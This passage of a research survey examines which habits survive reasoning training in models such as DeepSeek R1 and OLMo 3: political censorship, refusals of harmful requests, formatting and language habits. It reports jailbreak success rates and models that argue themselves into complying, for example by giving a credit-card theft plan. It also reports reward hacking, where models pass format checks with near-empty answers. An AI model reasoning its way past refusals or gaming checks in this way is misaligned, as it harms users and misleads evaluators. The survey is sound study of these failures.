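The clearest difference between the two behaviors is that R1 usually ends its reasoning immediately on a direct political question and gives a reply that seems memorized. On harmful requests it often reasons, and the reasoning itself can be harmful. R1 scores better on HarmBench when its reasoning is hidden, which means that in many cases it wrote something harmful in its reasoning and then gave a safer answer. A long chain of thought gives R1 many chances to reason its way into complying, and gives a jailbreak more reasoning to influence, while a fixed reply leaves almost no room for either.

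This would also explain why the censorship survived the last rule-based stage. That stage rewarded long chains of thought, which have little in common with replies that skip the reasoning, so its updates may have changed such replies very little. This mechanism is a guess.

Skipping the reasoning does not by itself make the model refuse. Rager and colleagues forced the distilled Llama model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three, including one about kinds of tea. The model also skipped its reasoning on its own before some short, ordinary answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that on a set of questions about cultural values, R1 wrote chains of thought of 500 to 700 tokens in English and often none in Chinese. So an empty chain of thought probably goes with any answer the model has memorized, including its political replies.

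The link to reasoning also shows that the censorship is fragile. When a user gets R1 to reason, it answers nearly every question in the set that Naseh and colleagues built. DeepSeek-AI's jailbreaks drew unsafe answers to 86% of harmful questions, so both behaviors mostly fail when users try to get around them. Censorship looks more reliable largely because the main measurement of it used plain questions.

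### An easier target

Direct questions about Xi Jinping or Taiwan are easy to recognize, and one kind of answer works for all of them. Harmful requests range from ransomware to eating disorders, and the right answer varies. DeepSeek-AI did not want R1 to refuse most of them. In its test in 50 languages, an answer that engaged safely with the question earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. To score well, a model has to learn judgment, and each attempt at a helpful answer risks producing an unsafe one.

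R1 censors questions about sensitive subjects but not summaries or translations of the same material. It seems to have learned little more than to recognize such questions, which fits with censorship being easy to learn.

However, the target may not have been as narrow as that suggests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes a dilemma, posed to R1 in Chinese, about whether an invented country should share clean energy technology with its neighbor. The question never mentioned China, but R1 answered with official language, saying that China had always upheld a shared future for mankind. R1's recognition of sensitive questions is therefore imprecise, at least in Chinese, since censors would have no reason to care about this one.

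### DeepSeek's priorities

According to Qiu and colleagues, Chinese rules require AI services to conform with state ideology, which gives Chinese companies a reason to control their models' political answers. The rules do not determine how companies do this. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and it clearly refused 13. Alibaba's website for the same model censored much more. Alibaba evidently relied on the service around the model, while DeepSeek-AI built censorship into R1's downloadable weights.

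For harmful requests, DeepSeek-AI did rely on a filter in its service, which flags conversations that contain certain keywords and has V3 review them against a list of standards. The service can withdraw flagged answers. With the filter, the share of R1's answers to jailbreaks that were unsafe fell from 85.9% to 4.3%. A developer with a filter that good has less reason to perfect the model's own refusals. But the same filter covers politics to some extent, since its second standard requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". So priorities alone do not explain why DeepSeek-AI would train political censorship into the model and leave much of the handling of harmful requests to the filter.

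DeepSeek-AI's priorities also don't explain why V3 censored far fewer of the same prompts than R1, since the company released V3 in December 2024, only a few weeks before R1 and under the same laws. Either its priorities changed within those weeks, which is possible, or R1's training instilled the habit more effectively. DeepSeek-AI probably taught censorship because of its priorities, and the training probably worked so well because it taught a set reply to easily recognized questions.

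### Releases after R1

If censorship and refusal depended on the same feature of training, they should have risen and fallen together in later models. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested harmful requests on four later versions. V3-0324 and R1-0528 are updates from March and May 2025, and V3.1 can answer with or without reasoning. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
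| --- | --- | --- |
| V3-0324 | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| V3.1, reasoning off | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| V3.1, reasoning on | 26.7% | 25.0% |

Direct requests succeeded about equally often on all four models. The first and last differed by five answers out of 120 (20 prompts in each of six categories). Resistance to jailbreaks improved a good deal, and V3.1 resisted them better when it reasoned. Reasoning therefore does not always weaken refusals, though the results for the smaller Qwen3 model in the tests by Latif and colleagues might suggest that it does.

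Censorship persisted through the same period and into V4, DeepSeek's 2026 generation. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports tests by CTGT, a San Francisco company, in which V4 Flash refused sensitive questions or softened its answers in China's favor, for example by claiming there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. CTGT then trained another model on V4 Flash's outputs, and that model acknowledged the camps. CTGT designed the new model for financial work, so its training examples probably contained few political answers. If so, the result agrees with the evidence from DeepSeek's own distilled models that a student model rarely picks up censorship unless it is trained on censored answers.

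In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha tested models on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. However, when Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited the United Nations. These tests can show that DeepSeek's models still censor, but not whether they censor more or less than R1 did, because they used different questions from those of Naseh and colleagues.

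The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, tested V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which reports no result for censorship or refusal. DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside safety evaluation of a later version, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and had no power to revise or veto its findings. That suggests the company is paying more attention to dangerous uses than it did with R1. In later releases, resistance to jailbreaks improved between March 2025 and V3.1, but direct refusals barely changed, and DeepSeek's models were still censoring political questions more than a year later.

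## Do refusals of harmful requests survive reasoning training in other models?

Refusals of harmful requests mostly survive reasoning reinforcement learning in the models that researchers have tested before and after it, with refusal rates falling by a few percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text reduces refusals much more. Many of the models cited to show that reasoning training makes a model unsafe learned to reason partly or wholly by imitating such text.

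### Eight before-and-after pairs

Cho and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Six had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, three trained by the team and three released by other groups. The other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts, of which 1,000 came from BeaverTails, a public collection covering many kinds of harm. One classifier scored each answer from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful), and another labeled it harmful or not.

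Reinforcement learning lowered the average harm score by 0.019, while SFT raised it by 0.828. The harmful-response rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The statistical test was a one-sided test for an increase in harm. Its p-value of 0.971 for reinforcement learning gives no sign of an increase on average, but individual models could still have become less safe.

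Some refusals survived. The totals below combine the paper's rates for each model on each set of prompts, counting every prompt equally. They match the published averages to within a tenth of a point, so the paper probably pools its results the same way.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
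| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
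| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

(The changes come from unrounded figures, so some differ by a tenth from the columns beside them.)

The rate of harmful answers fell in two of the six reinforcement-learning pairs. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to about 60% of the harmful prompts. The rate rose in the other four pairs, by 2.4 points on average. One of those four started from a pretrained model, so half of the six pairs started from a model with little refusal training to lose. The rate rose in all three pairs that started from an Instruct model, which had learned to refuse.

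The mathematics model's harmful-response rates may have fallen because its answers became vaguer rather than much safer. The classifier behind these rates does not count vague or very short answers as harmful. After training with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, the model's harmful-response rate on BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but its harm score on the same prompts fell only from 2.90 to 2.76.

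It is also unclear which model the REINFORCE++ training started from. Most of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the table of mathematics results lists the trained model under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If it had started there, its harmful-response rate would have risen by about 25 points, and the average change for reinforcement learning would be a rise of about 4 points instead of a fall. The table entry is probably a mistake, because the trained model solved 66.2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, close to the mathematics model's 65.6% and far from the Instruct model's 91.4%.

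Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the safest starting model, but its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Both figures have a standard error of about one point, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. BeaverTails accounted for almost all of the model's increase. On the other four sets, the rate moved by no more than 2.5 points, and not always upward. The 7B Instruct model's two increases on BeaverTails, from 14.3% to 14.9% and 17.1%, are small enough to be chance, so refusals survived fairly well in that model.

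### The amount of reasoning each method taught

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the only model in the study that went through both kinds of training, so it gives the fairest comparison between them. But the two methods improved its math by very different amounts. The starting model solved 13.3% of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. After reinforcement learning it solved 16.7%, which is probably one more problem out of 30. The versions trained with the other method, OpenThinker and s1.1, solved 60.0% and 53.3%.

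The reinforcement learning may have changed the 32B model very little. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, and they report training on GSM8K in the main text but on a harder set in the appendix. The model solved 95.5% of the GSM8K test questions before training. GRPO gets no signal from a problem the model always solves, so if GSM8K was the training data, most of the problems would have produced no update.

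Two explanations remain for the gap between 4.0 points and 15.2 or 34.3. Reinforcement learning may do less damage to refusals, or this run may have been too weak to damage them. The pair that started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B is some evidence for the first. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its harmful-response rate rose by only 2.6 points. But a pretrained model has hardly any trained refusals, so this pair cannot show how well they survive a large gain in reasoning.

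The prompt format may also have affected the comparison. The team put every harmful request into the bare format it had used to train its own models, which ended with an instruction to think step by step. OpenThinker and s1.1 came from other groups and may have been less used to this format. In a separate check on the reinforcement-learning version of the 32B model, changing the format changed the harm scores. But the SFT effect is large enough that format probably doesn't explain most of it.

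### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

The most striking evidence that reasoning training erodes refusals comes from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026), which tested nine reasoning models on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts. Afterward, they did so for between 60% and 95%, although no one had tried to trick them and the training had covered harmless subjects such as mathematics and code.

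In many cases, the models made up excuses for the user. Asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, s1.1-7B noted that this was a serious crime, suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, and then gave the plan. In other chains of thought, the models assumed that the request was for a story or that the user lived in a country where the act was legal. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. GPT-5 identified the excuses, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' hand labels on 250 examples.

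The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model recognized in its chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time.

The researchers also examined s1.1-7B's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token. They found one direction that separates responses in which the model complies from those in which it refuses, and another that tracks how harmful the model takes a request to be. At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already measured far higher on compliance than the model it was fine-tuned from. Each excuse in its reasoning then raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. Neither measure changed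 much when the researchers had the model rewrite the same sentence without an excuse.

The rates of 60% to 95% probably overstate the damage compared with other studies. The judge, also GPT-5, scored answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even if the answer was mostly unhelpful but contained one useful detail. s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to at least 60% of these prompts, but to 44% of those in the tests by Cho and colleagues, whose classifier ignored vague answers.

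The study is often taken as evidence about reasoning training in general, but the training behind the nine models varied:

| Models | Reasoning training |
| --- | --- |
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | SFT |
| R1 distillations of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | Distillation |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Unknown |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning after distillation |
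| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Reinforcement learning |

Five of the nine models had no reinforcement learning, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning had both imitation training and reinforcement learning with no measurement in between. The s1.1 models learned from only 1,000 examples, so even a little imitation training can do this damage.

Yong and Bach list Nvidia's Nemotron under reinforcement learning, but note in a footnote that Nvidia started from an R1 distillation. They compared Nemotron with the ordinary Qwen2.5 model from before the distillation, so the increase they measured includes the effect of both steps. Results from Latif and colleagues suggest that most of the increase came from the distillation. On two other benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation of Qwen that Nvidia started from answered 55.2% and 58.2% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 10.8% and 5.7% for a similar-sized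 Qwen2.5 Instruct model.

UniReason, the only model in the group trained with reinforcement learning alone, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning by itself can destroy refusals. But Yong and Bach identify its starting model only as "Qwen3", and Alibaba released both a pretrained and a finished version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. If UniReason started from the finished version, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers from under 5% to at least 60%. If it started from the pretrained version, it never had refusals to lose, and the comparison is between two models with separate training. Running the same 313 prompts on both versions of Qwen3 and checking the training record would settle this.

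### Distillation from DeepSeek-R1

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the model DeepSeek-AI distilled from it using R1's training examples. The two are the same model before and after training, and that training was distillation alone. The distilled model was less safe on all four English benchmarks of harmful requests.

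A study in Chinese, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), gives a more mixed picture of the same pair. The study was done for China Unicom, a telecommunications company, and tested all six of DeepSeek's distilled models. The table shows both sets of results for the 70B pair.

| Test | Source | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1 distillation |
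| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers, 5,694 prompts on many kinds of harm | Zhou and colleagues | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Safe answers, requests for help with cyberattacks | Zhou and colleagues | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Safe answers, misuse of a code interpreter | Zhou and colleagues | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Conversations without a phishing attempt | Zhou and colleagues | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers on identifying risky content, in Chinese | Zhang and colleagues | 87.4% | 82.6% |
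| Risky questions rejected, in Chinese | Zhang and colleagues | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Harmful answers, in Chinese (lower is safer) | Zhang and colleagues | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The clearest loss is the 27-point fall on the code interpreter test. Little further loss was possible on the phishing test because Llama already attempted phishing in 96% of conversations. When the distilled model did answer a harmful request, two reward models also rated its answers as more helpful. Part of the added danger in a reasoning model therefore comes from greater competence, not weaker refusals.

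In Chinese, the distilled Llama model rejected slightly more risky questions than the original and gave half as many harmful answers. The results by category may explain this. All six distilled models rejected fewer questions about discrimination than the models Zhang and colleagues compared them with, but five of the six rejected more questions about "violation of values". This category probably includes political subjects such as Taiwan and Tibet, which the distilled Llama model had learned to avoid, and a Chinese safety benchmark may well count such refusals as safe. If so, distillation taught the models to refuse political questions while weakening their refusals of questions about discrimination.

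These results are less reliable for the smaller models, because some of them may not have been compared with their own starting points. Zhang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the starting point of the 14B distillation, although both were trained from the same base model. The study's largest drop in identifying risky content, 9.8 points, is between these two models, but it may only mean that the distilled model learned less about safety from DeepSeek's examples than the Instruct model learned from Alibaba's.

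### Scores at each stage of OLMo 3

The developers of OLMo 3 released checkpoints from every stage of its training. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench (436 usable prompts) and AILuminate (1,200), and recorded the share of final answers that a judge labeled unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
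| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |

After SFT, the Think model went through preference training (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. Over both stages, its unsafe rate fell by 1.3 points on SORRY-Bench, about six answers, and rose by 1.5 points on AILuminate, about 18 answers, so refusals survived. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so refusals do not always need one to survive.

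The Instruct branch lost more safety, with its unsafe rate on AILuminate doubling from 4.8% to 9.8% after SFT. DPO raised the rate in both branches, so preference training accounts for at least some of the loss. A developer who measured only the finished Instruct model could easily blame reinforcement learning for all of it.

The gap between Think and Instruct was already 5.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 9.0 on AILuminate after SFT, and it narrowed to 3.7 and about 5.5 points by the end of training. This gap doesn't show that SFT on reasoning text eroded refusals in the Think branch, because the pretrained model didn't refuse to begin with. If the Instruct branch did start from Think's SFT checkpoint, further SFT on ordinary conversations cut the unsafe rate from 8.9% to 3.0%. SFT can strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on what the examples contain.

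*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the larger 32-billion-parameter Think model became safer at each training stage in the developers' own tests. Its HarmBench score, where higher is safer, rose from 66.5 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 73.5 in the finished model. A later release, OLMo 3.1, scored 89.7. These results suggest that refusals survive reasoning training, but they do not show that practicing mathematics and code improved safety, since a reinforcement-learning stage can reward other things as well.

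OLMo 3 also has a line called RL-Zero, whose versions were each made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model with a different kind of task. Latif and colleagues found unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench of 35.1% for the mathematics version and 25.7% for the code version, against 39.0% for the pretrained model. On AILuminate, the mathematics version was slightly less safe than the pretrained model, with unsafe rates of 39.2% and 35.4%. Mathematics training seems to leave a model that has had no refusal training about as unsafe as it was. The version trained on general tasks reached 55.7% on SORRY-Bench, possibly because it had learned to be helpful but not when to refuse. The tests used a different prompt format for the pretrained model, so small differences from it are weak evidence.

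Few commercial developers publish scores like these for each stage. Latif and colleagues tested three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests, so models can clearly reason well and refuse reliably. These rates are slightly too low because the scoring counted blocked and empty responses as safe. Correcting for this raises GPT-5.5's rate on AILuminate from 2.5% to 3.0%. But we can't tell from a finished model's score whether its refusals survived reasoning training or the developer restored them later. OpenAI has described a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before answering. When reasoning training includes refusal in this way, a low unsafe rate is not evidence that an earlier habit lasted.

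### Why imitation does more damage

SFT on reasoning text can make a model more likely to use words and habits that it would rarely have produced itself. Reinforcement learning trains only on answers the model wrote, so it has no direct effect on a style the model never samples. Tu and colleagues review several studies in which reinforcement learning mostly made a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, though they also cite work in which longer training produced new ones.

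The difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may matter most at the start of an answer. Earlier research that Latif and colleagues cite found that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a response. A model that begins with an apology will usually go on to refuse. In the examples that Yong and Bach print, the s1.1 models open their chains of thought on harmful requests with phrases like "so I need to figure out", as if starting a mathematics problem. If fine-tuning teaches a model to open every response by starting on the task, it replaces the opening that would have led to a refusal. Reinforcement learning on an Instruct model is less likely to change the opening, because the model's correct solutions already begin in its usual way.

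This explanation is a guess, but it would account for why s1.1-7B leaned toward complying before it had written any reasoning, and why the s1.1 models produced excuses that were not in their training examples. Yong and Bach searched the examples for words such as "fiction", "hypothetical" and "maybe the user" and found none. The model seems to have learned to keep working on a problem, and to have produced the excuses when a harmful request got in the way. Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data largely prevented the harmful answers, which is consistent with a habit that a few counterexamples can correct.

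Reinforcement learning is not gentler on every kind of refusal. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered:

| Model | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 1,136 | 2,492 |
| R1 distillation | 102 | 76 |
| Reinforcement-learning model | 103 | 63 |

By this measure, the reinforcement-learning models had lost the habit of declining to answer just as completely as the distilled ones had. A right-or-wrong reward directly discourages "I don't know", but it can affect refusals of harmful requests only indirectly. The counts might also match because the reinforcement-learning models started from distilled ones, as Nemotron did, and distillation had already removed the habit.

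### The share that belongs to supervised fine-tuning

In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reinforcement learning raised the harmful-response rate by 4.0 points, while SFT raised it by 15.2 points with OpenThinker's data and 34.3 points with s1.1's. If a developer applied both methods to one model and the increases simply added up, reinforcement learning would account for roughly a fifth of the total increase with OpenThinker's data and a tenth with s1.1's.

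That range is probably too favorable to reinforcement learning, because the run behind it taught the model so little. If stronger training did proportionally more damage, the shares could be closer to equal. The finished OLMo 3 Think model is evidence against this, since its refusals held up through a full reinforcement-learning stage, but UniReason may be evidence for it. Most of the erosion usually blamed on reasoning reinforcement learning probably comes from SFT on reasoning text. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually seems to add a smaller loss, which developers should still measure.

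Some of the apparent erosion comes from reasoning before the answer, not from either kind of training. When Latif and colleagues switched on Qwen3's reasoning without changing its weights, the unsafe rate rose by between 1.7 and 9.1 points at all four sizes they tested, though the smallest increase could be chance. These increases are as large as most of those Cho and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning. A comparison between an ordinary model and its reasoning successor therefore includes this effect, which can be separated by also testing the successor with its reasoning switched off.

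## Do formatting, language and identity habits survive?

Formatting habits usually survive reasoning reinforcement learning when a program scores them, and many become more reliable. Habits that don't affect the score are harder to predict. When DeepSeek-AI trained a small model on reasoning problems, the model increasingly mixed languages unless the company also rewarded it for keeping to one. Models trained to follow formatting rules follow more of them but answer the user's question less well. Opinions mostly survive preference training, but that is only indirect evidence about reasoning training. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether reasoning training changes which company a model names as its maker.

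### Tags and boxes

DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning inside tags specified in the prompt, with equal weight on each. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the reference. A correct answer without the box would probably have scored no better than a wrong one.

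Once a model has learned to use the required tags, GRPO strongly protects the habit. Suppose a model writes 16 correct answers to one question and leaves the tags out of one. That answer gets an advantage of about −3.9, the same size as the +3.9 for a lone correct answer among 15 wrong ones. If all 16 answers have the tags, the tag reward has no effect on the update. GRPO does not protect tone this way on mathematics problems, because a curt answer scores as well as a friendly one.

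Nothing protects the habit of explaining the result to the user either. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero gave only the final answer after its reasoning, and that DeepSeek-AI had V3 write the short worked solutions that taught Dev1 to explain itself. V3-Base had never learned to write explanations for users, so R1-Zero had no such habit to lose, but 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning did not create one.

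R1's ability to follow formatting instructions held steady through its main reasoning stage, judging by its IF-Eval scores. DeepSeek-AI still lists structured output among R1's weaknesses, but expected to fix this in the next version because it is easy to build a reinforcement-learning task that scores structure.

### Obeying the rule without answering the question

The developers of OLMo 3 did include formatting instructions in their reinforcement learning, alongside other tasks. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied the effect on the rest of the answer. They used IFBench, a benchmark that adds rules to ordinary requests, such as a ban on using any word more than five times. A program checks whether the response obeys the rule, and a language model separately rates from 1 to 10 how well the response answers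 the request.

The team compared three pairs of released OLMo 3 checkpoints, each pair being the same model after preference training and then after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In every pair, the later checkpoint followed more rules but gave worse answers. These are proper before-and-after comparisons, but OLMo 3's training mixed formatting rules with other tasks, so they can't show whether practice on mathematics and code contributed to the decline in answer quality.

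Yoon and colleagues also trained models themselves, using GRPO on 95,373 requests with one to five rules each. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The rewards were verifiable but the tasks were not reasoning problems, so the runs show how a rule-based reward affects habits it doesn't score, not how mathematics training affects them. The table gives averages over the five setups. CALIF is the team's method for limiting the damage.

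| | Before | After ordinary training | After training with CALIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses that obeyed the rules | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Quality of the answer (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |

Many of the trained models' answers were nearly empty. Asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, using "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model listed the four words with the marks and defined none of them. Asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, it replied "config". Both responses passed the program's check. In the smallest model without reasoning, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

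DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger commercial model, did something similar. When a rule required exactly five numbers in the response, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00 for quality. Its answer to the same request without the rule scored 9.33. All the leading models in that comparison answered well without a rule, so they could still write full answers but stopped doing so when they had a rule to satisfy.

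Quality scores fell by an average of 1.26 points even on requests where a model had already obeyed the rule before training, and by 2.05 points where it learned to obey the rule. Some loss is unavoidable because a rule can make a good answer harder to write, but the trained models and their predecessors faced the same rules. If the judge saw only the request, it may have marked down odd formatting that the rule required, though that can't explain one-word replies.

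The loss extended to other kinds of instruction. On three further benchmarks, whose criteria a program can't easily check, ordinary training improved only 14 of 45 scores. Models that reasoned before answering did better, improving on 9 of their 18 scores compared with 5 of 27 for the others. This is mildly encouraging for reasoning models, but the result comes from two small models, and the team used a higher learning rate for the reasoning versions.

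A stronger KL penalty preserved answer quality but prevented nearly all of the improvement in rule-following that the training was meant to produce. Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.05 on the smallest model. Its quality score stayed at 3.98, but the share of responses that obeyed the rules rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 41.4% under the usual penalty.

CALIF also bases the reward on how probable a response is. Before training, the model writes one response to each request with its rules and another without them. The program then calculates the probability that the original model assigns to each response, given the request without the rules. These two probabilities become a lower and an upper limit. During training, a response that obeys at least one rule earns a small bonus if its probability falls between the limits. A response below the lower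 limit keeps its ordinary reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward.

The upper limit is there because rewarding probable responses without one made the model repeat itself. Its average response grew to 1,677 tokens and its quality score fell to 1.91. With both limits, the models kept their original quality, but their rule-following improved less than half as much as it did under ordinary training.

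### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning about a single problem. DeepSeek-AI suggests that this came from V3-Base, whose pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. A reward for correct answers doesn't discourage this, since a solution that switches languages can still be correct.

DeepSeek-AI trained its 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model by reinforcement learning twice from the same starting point, once with a reward for keeping to one language and once without. The model's language grew steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but consistency stayed stable with it. The model did about as well on mathematics either way and slightly worse on coding with the reward. This is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning training can erode a habit it doesn't reward, though it comes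 from one model and one developer.

The reward itself is simple:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek-AI added this directly to the rest of the score. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question in Chinese, all with the proper tags. Two are correct and two are wrong, and in one of each pair a fifth of the words in the chain of thought are English. Leaving out the tag reward, which is the same for all four, the calculation is:

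| Answer | Correct | Words in Chinese | Total reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 100% | 2.0 | +1.18 |
| B | Yes | 80% | 1.8 | +0.78 |
| C | No | 100% | 1.0 | −0.78 |
| D | No | 80% | 0.8 | −1.18 |

Answer B still gets a positive advantage, so training makes its mixture of languages more probable, though it reinforces answer A's plain Chinese more. The language reward has much more influence on problems the model has already mastered. If all four answers were correct, the correctness reward would cancel out, and the two Chinese answers would get advantages of +1 and the two mixed answers −1. That is as strong as the usual signal for correctness, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, however small it is.

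This may be why DeepSeek-AI had to keep training its models to stick to one language for the habit to survive in R1. For Dev1's examples, the company had V3 translate R1-Zero's reasoning into the language of the question. It then trained Dev2 with the language reward, but still removed mixed-language chains of thought from Dev2's output before using it to train Dev3. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, the company again saw frequent mixing, especially when the training questions were in several languages, and it used the reward there too.

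*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model may reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. Every question in its reinforcement learning was in one of those two languages, so the language reward never applied to questions in other languages. The reward also covered only the chain of thought, not the final answer. DeepSeek-AI again suspects that V3-Base contributes to the problem, because a model may get better results by reasoning in the languages it knows best. The paper doesn't report how often R1 replies in the wrong language or whether an earlier checkpoint did so less often, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training made the problem worse.

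### Words that spread during training

Reinforcement learning can also make a model pick up new verbal habits. R1-Zero almost never wrote "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI also counted ten words that suggest a model is checking its work, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as common as at the start. None of these words was rewarded directly, but GRPO makes a word more common if it often appears in correct answers.

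A longer answer limit probably accounts for some of the jump in "wait". At about step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and answers suddenly grew longer, which gave the model more room to reconsider.

Saying "wait" may help a model reason, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit with no such use. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a personality called "Nerdy" that users could select. During reinforcement learning, one reward encouraged a playful style for that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was roughly 78 times as common per response in Nerdy's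 responses as in others.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common during training in responses with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it, though presumably from a much lower level. OpenAI then found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5's training had already begun by then, and that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid them.

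This reward was for style, not correct answers, so the episode is not an example of reasoning training. But a habit can persist by the same route in reasoning models. DeepSeek-AI trained Dev3 and the small distilled models largely on Dev2's correct solutions, so those models would have picked up any harmless verbal habit in the solutions.

### Opinions on contested subjects

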